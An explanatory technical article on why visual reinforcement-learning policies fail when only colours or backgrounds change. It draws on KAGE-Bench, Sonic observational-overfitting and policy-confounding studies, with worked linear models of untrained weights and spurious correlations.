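# Why visual reinforcement-learning policies overfit to training colours and fail on unseen ones

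## Pixel policies and changes of appearance

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action and gets a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. A pixel policy is a rule that chooses the action from a camera image or a video game frame. Pixel policies steer simulated cars, move robot arms and play arcade games, but it is well documented that they can master a task and then fail when only the colours on the screen change. In *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), agents trained to run and jump through a simple platform game with a black background succeeded 90 percent of the time on black and 7 percent on purple. Newer methods still have this weakness. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise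 that minor changes of background, lighting or camera position can substantially degrade such policies.

### From latent state to action

In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a small driving simulator, the program stores the car's position, heading and speed and the shape of the track. These facts form the latent state, which together with the driver's action determines what happens next and what reward follows. The agent observes only a top-down picture of 96 by 96 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue (RGB), so a frame contains 27,648 numbers. The rule that draws the picture from the latent state is called the observation function, or renderer.

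The agent outputs three numbers, for steering, gas and brake. Each frame subtracts 0.1 points and each newly visited track tile adds 1000/N points, where N is the number of tiles. The return is the total of these points, so a full lap in 732 frames has a return of 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. The colour of the grass affects neither the car's motion nor the return, so it is a nuisance feature. The simulator has an option that changes the track and background colours at every restart without changing how the car drives.

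The usual mathematical description, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function r and a distribution ρ₀ of starting states. Adding images o and an observation function O(o | s) turns it into a partially observable process. A pixel policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action for each image. Its expected return is

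J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A pixel policy uses a neural network to turn images into actions. Cherepanov and colleagues use a typical one. It takes a frame of 128 by 128 pixels and divides every colour value by 255. Three convolutional layers then slide small filters across the picture. Each of the 32 filters in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the 192 colour values in a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A further layer condenses the result into 512 features. The layers up to this point form the encoder. The action layer then converts the features into eight scores, one for each combination of the left, right and jump keys. A parallel layer estimates the return still to come, which is used only in training. Nothing in this arithmetic sets the player or the platforms apart from the backdrop, so the network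 treats them differently only if training finds weights that do so.

Four training algorithms recur in the literature. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the agent in parallel, all of which update one shared network. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience and encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for choosing actions more randomly. In their standard form, all four optimise behaviour only on the images produced in training.

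### A new renderer as a new policy

Let ξ be a visual setting, such as the background colour, and let M_ξ be the underlying task M rendered under that setting. An appearance shift is a change from ξ to ξ′ that alters the observation function from O_ξ to O_ξ′ but leaves P, r and ρ₀, and therefore M, unchanged.

A pixel policy assigns actions to images, so it does not yet say what the agent will do in a given latent state. To find out, fix a state s. The renderer draws an image o with probability O_ξ(o | s), and the policy then picks action a with probability π(a | o). Averaging over all the images that the state could produce gives

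π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s).

Cherepanov and colleagues call this the induced state policy. If the renderer always draws the same image for a given state, the integral reduces to the policy's response to that image.

Their theorem is that J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M), meaning that the return of the pixel policy under setting ξ equals the return of the induced state policy in the unchanged task. By construction, the pixel policy's action has distribution π_ξ given the state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so an image can influence the future only through the action it prompts. Both processes therefore have the same initial state distribution, action probabilities and transition rule. Their sequences of states and actions have the same distribution, and so does anything computed from those sequences, such as return, distance covered or success. Recolouring the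 background thus has the same effect as changing the agent's policy, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

For example, a toy version of the platform game has two states, "ground ahead" and "gap ahead", and two actions, run and jump. Running when there is ground ahead earns 1 point and brings the agent to a gap. Jumping the gap earns 1 point and brings it back to the ground. A wrong action earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. The image is a single grey pixel, which is white (255) when there is ground ahead and the background colour when there is a gap. An agent trained on a black background has learned the rule "jump if the pixel is below 128".

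| Latent state | Pixel on black | Action | Pixel on light grey | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground ahead | 255 | run | 255 | run |
| Gap ahead | 0 | jump | 200 | run |

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts on the ground. On black it earns 1 point at every step, so its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On light grey it earns 1 point, reaches the gap, runs against it and stays there forever, so its return is 1. The new colour flips one action out of two and reduces the return by nine tenths. The size of the loss depends on where the flipped action leads, so the number of flipped actions alone does not predict it.

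The theorem requires a memoryless policy, one that chooses its action from the current image alone. The agents in KAGE-Bench meet this condition because they receive a single frame. Many other game-playing agents receive the last few frames, so their actions depend on where the player has been as well as where it is. If the renderer is deterministic, one can extend the argument to these agents by treating the last few states as one state.

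The return also depends on how often the renderer draws a random colour. Suppose the toy background is black or light grey with equal probability. If the renderer draws a new colour at every step, the induced policy jumps at a gap half the time and the return is about 6.9. If it draws the colour once per episode, half the episodes return 10 and half return 1, for an average of 5.5. In the second case, the colour belongs in ξ, and one applies the theorem to each colour separately before averaging. Cherepanov and colleagues define performance over a range of visual settings in this way.

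### Measuring the fall

A test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training in the new condition. Kirk and colleagues define the problem using two sets of conditions. The agent trains in the first set for a fixed number of steps, and its score is its expected return in the second. An agent with memory may still adjust its behaviour within a single episode.

The generalisation gap is the return under the training appearance minus the return under the new one. In the toy game it is 10 − 1 = 9. The points belong to the particular game, so comparisons across tasks often use a relative fall instead, for instance in the success rate:

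ΔSR = (SR_train − SR_eval) / SR_train × 100%.

A drop from 90 percent success to 45 percent is a gap of 45 points and a relative fall of 50 percent. Either measure can mislead on its own. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score. A relative fall can also hide which policy performs better. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) recalculated results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 visual benchmark. In its hardest weather and lighting condition for simulated driving, a training method called DrQ lost about 40 percent of its return and another called SRM lost about 51 percent. SRM still drove far better, with a return of 45 against DrQ's 23, because it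 started from a higher return.

Return can miss failures that show up in the success rate. The reward in KAGE-Bench is given for covering new ground, with penalties for jumping, standing still and elapsed time, whereas success means covering 490 units of distance before the episode ends. Heavy pixel noise lowered the return by 210 points, and replacing the player's circular figure with a line lowered it by 190, so the two changes look about equally harmful by return alone. But success fell from 90 to 13 percent with the noise and only from 70 to 49 percent with the line. Similarly, darkening the edges of the frame reduced the average distance only from 416 to 407 units, while success fell from 80 to 16 percent. The agents keep running and collect most of the reward for progress, but they usually fall short of 490 units.

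Success rate can also mislead. An agent that holds down right and jump at every step, regardless of the image, succeeds in 59 percent of episodes. But its return is about −5,000, because it jumps 500 times and loses 10 points each time. That is lower than the −3,892 of an agent that acts at random and never succeeds, so one has to read the two measures together. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues take the best value that a measure reached at any point in training, separately for the old and the new appearance. A single policy chosen without testing on the new colours can therefore do worse than these numbers suggest.

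### Keeping appearance apart from the task

A test can differ from training in more than appearance. Kirk and colleagues describe the tasks in a family by a context, such as a level number or a friction coefficient. The context can affect the observation function, the transitions, the reward or the starting state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same scheme. In an appearance shift, the context affects only the observation function. A new arrangement of platforms changes the starting state, a slippery road changes the transitions, and a new destination changes the reward.

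Changes of appearance need different remedies from changes of dynamics or goal. If the dynamics or goal change, the old behaviour may be wrong even for an agent that can observe the full latent state. If only the appearance changes, the best behaviour in each latent state stays the same, but the agent fails to produce it. The exception is when the image no longer contains the information needed to choose that behaviour. If the toy background turned white, gap and ground would look identical, and no rule applied to that pixel could tell them apart.

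Suppose now that a test changes the renderer from ξ to ξ′ and the task from M to M′ at once. The measured gap then has two parts:

J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M′) = [J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M)] + [J(π_ξ′; M) − J(π_ξ′; M′)].

The first bracket is the performance lost when the appearance changes but the task stays the same. The second is the performance lost when the task also changes, for a policy that the new appearance has already altered. The experiment measures only their sum. A gap of 9 could come entirely from the colours or entirely from the layout, and a small gap could hide a large loss in one bracket offset by an easier level in the other. Procgen, a widely used set of arcade games, has this problem because a single random seed sets both the looks and the layout of each level. Agents train on 200 generated levels and are then tested on the full range. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues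 catalogued, 29 varied the observation function, and only 10 of those varied nothing else.

KAGE-Bench avoids the problem by pairing each training condition with a test condition that differs in exactly one visual parameter, so a change in performance can be attributed to that parameter. All 34 pairs are in one two-dimensional game, which limits the benchmark's breadth.

Separating different kinds of visual change also matters. In the RL-ViGen results for a simulated robot hand, the method PIE-G lost about 30 percent of its success under the hardest colour changes and 81 percent under the hardest camera changes, while the method SGQN lost about 64 and 43 percent. Their average losses across the two conditions are nearly equal, at 56 and 53 percent, even though PIE-G copes much better with colour changes.

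Researchers classify changes of background colour differently. Wibowo and colleagues treat a background that keeps its colour for a whole episode as part of the initial state and a moving background as part of the transition dynamics. They count only changes such as a new camera position as changes of the observation function. Cherepanov and colleagues assign all background colour to the renderer. Either description fits the same experiment, but the choice affects how one reads the literature. Wibowo and colleagues report that none of the studies they mapped tests a change of the observation function, but under their definition a study of recoloured backgrounds would not have counted as such a test. When a colour influences neither movement nor reward, assigning it to the renderer is useful because the latent task stays the same and the theorem about induced policies applies directly.

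## Colours that never vary in training

If the background is black in every training image, its colour carries no information about what to do. One might expect the agent to learn to ignore it. But as long as the colour stays the same, a policy that ignores it and a policy that depends on it can choose exactly the same actions and earn the same reward, so training has no reason to favour either. The difference appears only when the colour changes. (Backgrounds that do carry information, for instance about how far the agent has come, mislead it in another way.)

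### A weight without a gradient

A linear model shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, far simpler than any real agent. Suppose the agent computes a single score,

z = u·x + w·c + b,

and jumps if z is above zero and runs otherwise. The object feature x is 1 if there is a gap ahead and 0 if there is ground. The background brightness c ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. Training sets the two weights u and w and the constant b.

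If every training image has the same brightness c₀, the last two terms always add up to the same number, k = w·c₀ + b. Training can find a good value for k, but w and b are underdetermined, because many pairs of values give the same k and therefore the same training performance. For example, if the training colour is a medium grey with c₀ = 0.5 and the task requires k = −1, then w = 0 with b = −1 works, and so does w = 4 with b = −3. A new brightness c₁ changes the score by w·(c₁ − c₀), so changing the colour to white (c₁ = 1) leaves the score the same with the first pair but raises it by 2 with the second.

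Where w ends up depends on the training procedure. Training moves each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the training loss L changes with that weight. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z)·c and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z.

Under plain gradient descent, w therefore moves c₀ times as far as b. On a black background c₀ is zero, so w gets no gradient and keeps its random initial value, whatever the loss and however long training lasts.

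Suppose that training on black has found u = 2 and b = −1, and that w started at −1.5.

| Latent state | Background c | Score z = 2x − 1.5c − 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground ahead | 0 (black) | −1 | run |
| Gap ahead | 0 (black) | 1 | jump |
| Ground ahead | 0.8 (light grey) | −2.2 | run |
| Gap ahead | 0.8 (light grey) | −0.2 | run |

The policy is perfect on black. On light grey, the colour term subtracts 1.2 from every score, and the agent no longer jumps at gaps. If w had started at +1.5, the colour term would have added 1.2, and the agent would have jumped even with solid ground ahead. Both versions behave identically throughout training. In both, the colour term changes the agent's action only when the brightness exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so a dark grey would do no harm.

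Black is special only because dividing colour values by 255 leaves it at exactly zero. If a program rescaled colours to run from −1 to 1, medium grey would be zero instead and would give w no gradient. The training data would still determine only the sum of w·c₀ and b.

### Training on three colours

A real background colour has three channels, so the score becomes

z = u·x + w_R·R + w_G·G + w_B·B + b,

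with R, G and B between 0 and 1. Training on black leaves all three channel weights at their starting values.

Now suppose that the background is pure red (1, 0, 0) in some episodes, pure green (0, 1, 0) in others and pure blue (0, 0, 1) in the rest. The colour term is then w_R, w_G or w_B. If the agent is to give the same score to the same objects on all three backgrounds, the three weights must be equal. Calling their common value w, the score is

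z = u·x + w·(R + G + B) + b.

In every training image R + G + B equals 1, so training still fixes only the sum w + b. The agent's response to overall brightness, w, remains free, but a change of hue that leaves R + G + B the same no longer affects its score. With u = 2, w = 0.8 and b = −1.8, for example, the agent scores −1 on the ground and 1 at a gap on each of the three training colours. A white background, where R + G + B is 3, adds 1.6 to both scores and makes the agent jump on solid ground. A fourth training colour of a different overall brightness, such as black, would force w to zero and remove the dependence on brightness.

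The agent can earn the reward without equal scores, since each score only needs to be on the right side of zero. Even without equal scores, the linear model handles some unseen colours correctly, because its score on a mixture of two colours is the same mixture of their scores. If the agent jumps at a gap on red and on blue, it must also jump on a colour halfway between them.

This matters because KAGE-Bench trains agents on red, green and blue and tests them on purple, lime and indigo. Cherepanov and colleagues name the colours but don't give their RGB values. In the standard web palette, listed in W3C's *CSS/Properties/color/keywords*, purple is (128, 0, 128), almost exactly halfway between red and blue. Indigo is (75, 0, 130), a somewhat darker mixture of the same two. Lime is (0, 255, 0), the same as pure green in the calculation above, while the palette's green is only half as bright,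 at (0, 128, 0). The next table shows how much each test colour would change the score, using the example's colour term of 0.8 on the training backgrounds.

| Test colour | R + G + B | Change if "green" is (0, 255, 0) | Change if "green" is (0, 128, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1.004 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Indigo | 0.804 | −0.157 | −0.157 |
| Lime | 1.000 | 0 | +0.794 |

An action flips here only with a change of 1, so none of the three colours flips one. But if KAGE-Bench follows the web palette, a lime background has twice as much green as any training background, which puts it well outside their range. The illustration then predicts little trouble on purple and indigo and possibly some on lime.

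### Where the illustration stops holding

The first layer of the KAGE-Bench network computes sums of this kind. Each of its 32 filters covers 8 by 8 pixels, with 64 weights for each colour channel. If a patch shows only flat background, the filter's output is R·S_R + G·S_G + B·S_B + b, where S_R, S_G and S_B are the sums of the red, green and blue weights and b is the bias. If the background is black, the output is just b. The filter is applied at 31 × 31 = 961 positions in the frame, and a new background colour changes its output by the same amount wherever the patch is pure background.

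However, the same filter also passes over the player and the platforms. A weight whose input is zero in the black sky can have a nonzero input over a coloured object, so it does get a gradient. Training then changes it in whatever way helps the agent respond to objects. A filter that responds to the blue in a platform will also respond to a blue sky, so its response to the new background may be learned rather than left over from random initialisation.

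Weight sharing makes no difference to a colour channel that is zero across the whole frame. KAGE-Bench's default platforms are cyan, and in several of its experiments the player is a teal circle. In the web palette, cyan is (0, 255, 255) and teal is (0, 128, 128), so a frame with only these two colours on black contains no red. Every term in the gradient of a first-layer weight includes a pixel value from that weight's channel as a factor, so all 2,048 red weights in the first layer would get no gradient from such frames, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Green and blue would be equal in every pixel, so their weights would get equal gradients, and the difference between them would stay at its starting value. A purple background adds red, and blue without green, so the red weights would get gradients and the green and blue weights would get different ones. This is a calculation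 from the colour names, and it applies to the black-background experiments only if they used the teal player and the web palette.

Real networks are also nonlinear. After each convolutional layer, the KAGE-Bench network replaces negative outputs with zero. If a filter's output is already negative, a colour that lowers it further has no effect, but a colour that makes it positive sends a signal to weights in the next layer that may never have received one. In a corner of the frame that shows only sky during training, the filter's output is constant, and the later weights attached to it are underdetermined for the same reason as w in the linear model. The guarantee about mixtures also fails, because a nonlinear network can act correctly on red and on blue but incorrectly on purple.

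### The ten background pairs of KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench allows a rough comparison with these predictions. Its platform game has 93 adjustable parameters, and each episode lasts 500 steps. Cherepanov and colleagues ran a pilot sweep over the visual parameters with an ordinary PPO agent, then picked the benchmark's 34 pairs to show a range of gaps, from mild to severe. The average gap is therefore weak evidence of how often a random change of colour would do harm. Contrasts between individual pairs are more informative.

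For each pair, the researchers trained ten agents from different random seeds, each for 25 million steps, or 50,000 episodes. The agent learns from 128 copies of the game at once and updates its network after 128 steps in each copy. After every 300 of these rounds, or about five times per run, the researchers tested it in 128 episodes under each of the two appearances. They averaged the best result of each run over the ten seeds to show how much transfer a method can achieve in principle. Ten of the 34 pairs change the background.

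| Training background | Test background | Success in training (%) | Success in test (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 90 | 1 | 98.9 |
| Black | Purple | 90 | 7 | 92.2 |
| Black | Purple, lime, indigo | 90 | 1 | 98.9 |
| Black | 128 photographs and scenes | 90 | 6 | 93.3 |
| Black (skeleton player) | Purple | 95 | 1 | 99.0 |
| Red, green, blue | Purple, lime, indigo | 80 | 65 | 18.8 |
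| One image | Another image | 94 | 85 | 9.6 |
| One image (skeleton player) | Another image | 97 | 89 | 8.3 |
| Three images | Another image | 77 | 78 | −1.3 |
| Three images (skeleton player) | Another image | 97 | 98 | −1.0 |

When tested on the same three colours, agents trained on black lost 98.9 percent of their success, while those trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8 percent. The illustration predicts a difference in this direction, since training on black leaves three channel weights free and training on the three colours leaves only one. It is also consistent with some loss on lime. The game picks one of the three test colours at random for each episode, and the published success rate pools them, so it does not show whether lime caused most of the failures.

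The linear model also partly explains the results with photographs. A single photograph contains many colours of different brightness, and in the linear model four suitably different colours are enough to force all three channel weights to zero, so a new photograph should have no effect. However, agents trained on one image lost 8 to 10 percent of their success on another, and only those trained on three images lost nothing. The loss must come from something the linear model leaves out, perhaps shapes or textures in the new image that resemble platforms. This loss is still small compared with the 93.3 percent that agents trained on black lost when tested on photographs.

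If the harm comes from random starting weights, a few agents should escape it by luck, and the spread between seeds hints that one did. Mean success on purple was 7 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. One agent at about 60 percent and nine at about 1 percent would produce these figures, although other combinations are possible. None of the ten agents with the skeleton player seems to have escaped, as their mean was 1 percent with almost no spread. If the skeleton's pixels contain some red, as a bone-coloured figure's would, the red channel was not fully dark in those runs and its weights did get a gradient. Success on purple collapsed anyway, so the failure would not require untrained red weights.

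If the new colour overrode everything else the agents saw, each agent would repeat one action regardless of what was in front of it. Four of the eight actions include a jump, and an agent that jumps at every step loses 5,000 points per episode. If the starting weights determined the repeated action at random, the average return would be about −2,500 or lower. The actual return on purple was −1,708, though this figure averages the best test of each run. Either the agents still respond to objects to some degree, or the new colour suppresses jumping more often than it triggers it.

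Cherepanov and colleagues also tested agents trained on black against a growing set of colours, starting with black and white and then adding red, green and blue in turn. Each episode shows one colour, and the colours are equally frequent, so the share of episodes on the familiar black shrinks from a half to a fifth. Success falls with each addition, but it would fall in the same way if all the new colours were equally harmful, so the decline does not show that the later colours are harder.

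### Other explanations and a test with weight penalties

The ten pairs are consistent with underdetermined weights but don't prove that explanation. An agent trained on black could instead have learned the rule that anything not black is an object, and would then treat a purple sky as a wall. That rule would produce much the same table. Distance between colours is a weaker explanation, because purple in the web palette is about as far from black as it is from red or blue. Training on a single flat colour other than black would help to separate these explanations, but none of the ten pairs includes this test.

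A more direct experiment would be to find any first-layer weights, or combinations of weights, that got no gradient during training, set them to zero in the finished agent, and test it on purple again. Its behaviour on black would stay exactly the same. Its success on purple should rise if leftover starting values cause the failure, but change little if the cause is a learned rule about non-black pixels.

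L2 regularisation adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the training background is always black, nothing opposes this pull on w, so the penalty would eventually remove the score's dependence on background colour. With any other constant colour, the penalty would reduce that dependence. If the penalty also covers b, the smallest weights that keep w·c₀ + b equal to k are w = k·c₀/(1 + c₀²) and b = k/(1 + c₀²). For c₀ = 0.5 and k = −1, this gives w = −0.4 and b = −0.8. A white background then changes the score by only −0.2, too little to change an action in the example.

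Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, ran a test that bears on this prediction. They trained PPO agents for 100 million steps on one level of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level, and then changed only the style of the background. Success fell from 100 to 34.6 percent. Adding an L2 penalty made no measurable difference, as success still fell from 98.3 to 34.1 percent. Two other standard regularisers did not help either. Success after the change was 25.3 percent with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and 31.5 percent with batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. Each figure is the mean of only three runs, with standard deviations between about 5 and 13 points.

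This result counts against leftover starting weights as the main cause of failure in CoinRun. It is weaker evidence against that cause in KAGE-Bench, partly because the penalty may have been too weak. Lee and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001. Under plain gradient descent with KAGE-Bench's learning rate of 0.0005, this penalty would need millions of updates to halve a weight that gets no other gradient, and a KAGE-Bench run has fewer than 40,000. But KAGE-Bench uses the Adam optimiser, which enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients and would shrink such a weight much faster.

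The backgrounds also differ. CoinRun draws themed backdrops, and an agent that replays one level may see the same part of the backdrop before the same obstacle each time. The background would then help the agent choose actions, and the weights that respond to the background would get a gradient that works against the penalty.

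## Backgrounds that correlate with progress

A background that scrolls as the agent moves shows how far the agent has come. If the level never changes, the agent can sometimes choose its next action from the background alone. A link between a nuisance feature and progress or reward is a spurious correlation if it holds in training but not elsewhere. Training strengthens the agent's response to a correlated background because that response helps it earn reward, while its response to a constant background is left largely to chance.

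### The Sonic scoreboard

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the player runs from left to right, and rewarded them for moving forward. They stopped training at a reward of 5,000 and measured the average reward on 11 unseen levels. Their saliency maps, which mark the parts of a frame that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, as well as clouds and background textures.

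A timer is useful because the game is deterministic. The same key presses from the same start always produce the same frames, so an agent with a fixed routine reaches each obstacle at the same moment in every attempt. Jumping at 12 seconds then works as well as jumping at the spikes. An agent that was shown only the scoreboard, and could see neither the player nor the obstacles, still reached 5,000 in training.

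They then covered only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains of 89 and 120 points are probably more than noise, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. These gains are small compared with the gap between about 5,000 points in training and 1,100 on unseen levels. Much of that gap must have other causes, since the unseen levels have different layouts and the clouds and textures stayed visible.

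In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm learned to take a book off a shelf by imitating demonstrations. The demonstrations contained two strategies in equal numbers, but each appeared more often with one background colour, and for horizontal pulls that colour was white. In tests on a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44 percent of attempts. *CUPID* then identified horizontal pulls on white as the demonstrations that contributed to failure and rebalanced the data, which raised success to 84 percent. Because this policy learned from demonstrations and not from reward, the result shows only that an image-based network can learn to link background colour with a strategy.

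### How a routine creates the correlation

In the bookshelf study, the researchers built the correlation into the data. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data, so its behaviour can create a correlation that nobody planned. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its example, an agent in a T-shaped maze has to reach the goal at the far end whose colour matches a green or purple signal. The agent sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. It earns 1 point at the right goal, loses 1 at the wrong one and loses 0.1 per step.

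In one maze, a trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the shortest path. Its location now shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. An agent that wandered at random could not infer the signal this way. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, then added a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. The agents' return dropped, even though they could have reached the same positions in the original maze. The Sonic timer is another case of policy confounding, since it indicates the player's position only while the player keeps to a routine.

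The training algorithm affects how strongly such habits form. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s, and let V be the average return over everything that looks the same to the agent. Their difference, the advantage A = Q − V, measures how much better than usual the action turned out. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proved that

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃),

where p is the share of this state and action among all those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average over the others. An experience that makes up 95 percent of its group gets a factor of 0.05, while one that makes up 5 percent gets 0.95. Routine steps therefore change the network little and rare departures from the routine change it more. With unlimited data the average update would be the same with Q as with A, so the benefit comes from training on small batches.

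In three small environments, Suau found that agents trained with action values (Q) failed when they left their usual path, while agents trained with advantages (A) coped. But PPO normally uses advantages, and the PPO agents in the T-maze still came to depend on their usual path, so training with advantages doesn't fully prevent the problem.

Learning to predict the remaining return, as the KAGE-Bench network does in training, can also make a network rely on timers and backdrops. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined games with generated levels where the agent sees only part of the level at a time. To predict the return accurately, the network had to memorise how many steps remained. A timer provides much of that information, and the action layer can use it too if it shares an encoder with the return predictor. Using separate networks to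 predict the return and choose actions gave both accurate predictions and good performance on new levels.

### One state, two inputs

To study the problem without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues wrote the observation on level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The invariant part f(s) shows things like the player, monsters and items in the same way on every level, while g_θ(s) shows level-specific background and textures. The function h combines the two, in the experiments by placing them side by side. Movement and reward are the same on every level. g_θ(s) changes with the state, unlike a constant background, so it can be as informative as f(s) on a single level.

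The smallest example has a state s that is a single random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent has one move to bring it to zero, so the target is a = −s. Its two inputs are s and θs, and its action is a = w₁s + w₂θs. If the cost is half the square of the new state s + a, the expected cost is

C = ½(1 + w₁ + θw₂)².

On a training level with θ = 1, the cost is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = −1. The weights (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−½, −½) all satisfy this, but only (−1, 0) gives zero cost for every θ.

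Gradient descent does not favour that solution. Both weights have the same gradient, 1 + w₁ + w₂, so they change by the same amount at each step and their difference stays constant. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.25, both go to −0.25, then −0.375, then −0.4375, and approach −½. If the weights start at different values from each other, they approach a different solution.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Action at θ = 1 | Action at θ = −1 | Cost at θ = −1 |
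|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | −s | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.9) | −s | 0.8s | 1.62 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) | −s | −s | 0 |

In the first row, the two terms cancel at θ = −1 and the agent does nothing. In the second, the agent pushes the state away from zero and does worse than one that never acts. In the third, the agent avoids the problem only because of a lucky start.

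Adding a training level with θ = −1 removes the ambiguity. The average cost over the two levels is ½[(1 + w₁)² + w₂²], which is zero only at (−1, 0), and gradient descent reaches that point from any starting weights. The second level has the same effect as a penalty on w₂.

Covering the scoreboard corresponds to setting θ = 0 in training. The output then depends only on the first weight, which goes to −1, while w₂ gets no gradient and keeps its starting value. The untrained w₂ is harmless if the feature stays covered in the test. Song and colleagues don't state whether the black rectangle stayed in place on the unseen Sonic levels. If it didn't, their result may understate the benefit of ignoring the scoreboard.

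### The linear-quadratic case

The same argument holds in many dimensions. In a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. Song and colleagues gave the agent two views of the state s: an invariant view, W_c s, whose matrix is the same on every level, and a level-specific view, W_θ s, whose matrix is random for each level. Both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so the agent can recover the full state from either view. By default, the invariant view had 100 numbers and the level-specific view 1,000.

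The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the two views stacked together. If a = Ps is the best action, then every matrix of the form

K = [αPW_cᵀ, (1 − α)PW_θᵀ]

is optimal on the training level, because its output is αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps. On a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s. The product W_θᵀW_θ′ averages zero over random levels, so on average the agent carries out only the fraction α of the right action. Only α = 1 is safe.

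To see which solution training finds, the researchers analysed a version with a single move, where s₁ = s₀ + a and the cost is ½‖s₁‖². Let n be the number of state dimensions, p the number of level-specific inputs, and Z the matrix W_c stacked on top of W_θ. The gradient with respect to K is (I + KZ)Zᵀ. For any K, each row of this gradient is a combination of the n rows of Zᵀ, so training on one level can change K in only n of its n + p input directions. With n = 10 and p = 1,000, training can change K in 10 directions, and K keeps its random starting values in the other 1,000. Starting K at zero avoids these leftover random values, but gradient descent then ends at α = ½, as in the scalar example.

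More levels allow training to reach more directions. For m levels whose level-specific views are perpendicular to one another, Song and colleagues derived the expected cost on a new level exactly. After some rearrangement it is

n(1 + nm/p) / [2(m + 1)²] + (ψ²n²/2) · [(m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p)],

where ψ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The first term is the cost of the smallest weights that fit the training levels. The second comes from leftover starting values. The cost on the training levels is zero, so the whole sum is generalisation gap. The table gives both terms for n = 10 and p = 1,000, with the untrained policy in the top row.

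| Training levels | Smallest solution | Leftover weights, ψ = 1 | Leftover weights, ψ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 74.8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Training on ten levels almost eliminates the harm from the shortcut itself but only halves the harm from the leftover weights. The leftover weights become harmless only when there are enough levels to cover nearly all the directions. A correlated background therefore leaves some weights underdetermined, as constant colours do, and smaller starting weights reduce the problem.

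In experiments on the full problem, which has infinitely many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many inputs would roughly double it. The formula for a single move doesn't predict this growth, because the formula's second term approaches a ceiling as p grows. The full problem's cost is not a convex function of K, and Song and colleagues suspect that this leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

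### Larger networks and memorisation

In the linear-quadratic problem, Song and colleagues found that larger networks overfit less, though one might expect the opposite. The gap shrank when they replaced K with a product of several matrices, and widening the layers also helped. Such a product can represent only the policies that a single matrix can, so the benefit must come from the path that gradient descent takes through the weights, an effect called implicit regularisation.

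The pattern was less regular in simulated control tasks with ten training levels. Wider networks helped on Swimmer, where the agent controls a swimming body, and deeper networks helped on CartPole, where it balances a pole. The results depended on the activation function, and stacking many tanh layers sometimes made training itself worse.

The convolutional networks received the state as an image, half of it generated by f and half by g_θ. NatureCNN (about 600,000 weights) generalised worst, IMPALA (622,000) did better, and IMPALA-LARGE (823,000) did best. The three networks rank in the same order on CoinRun.

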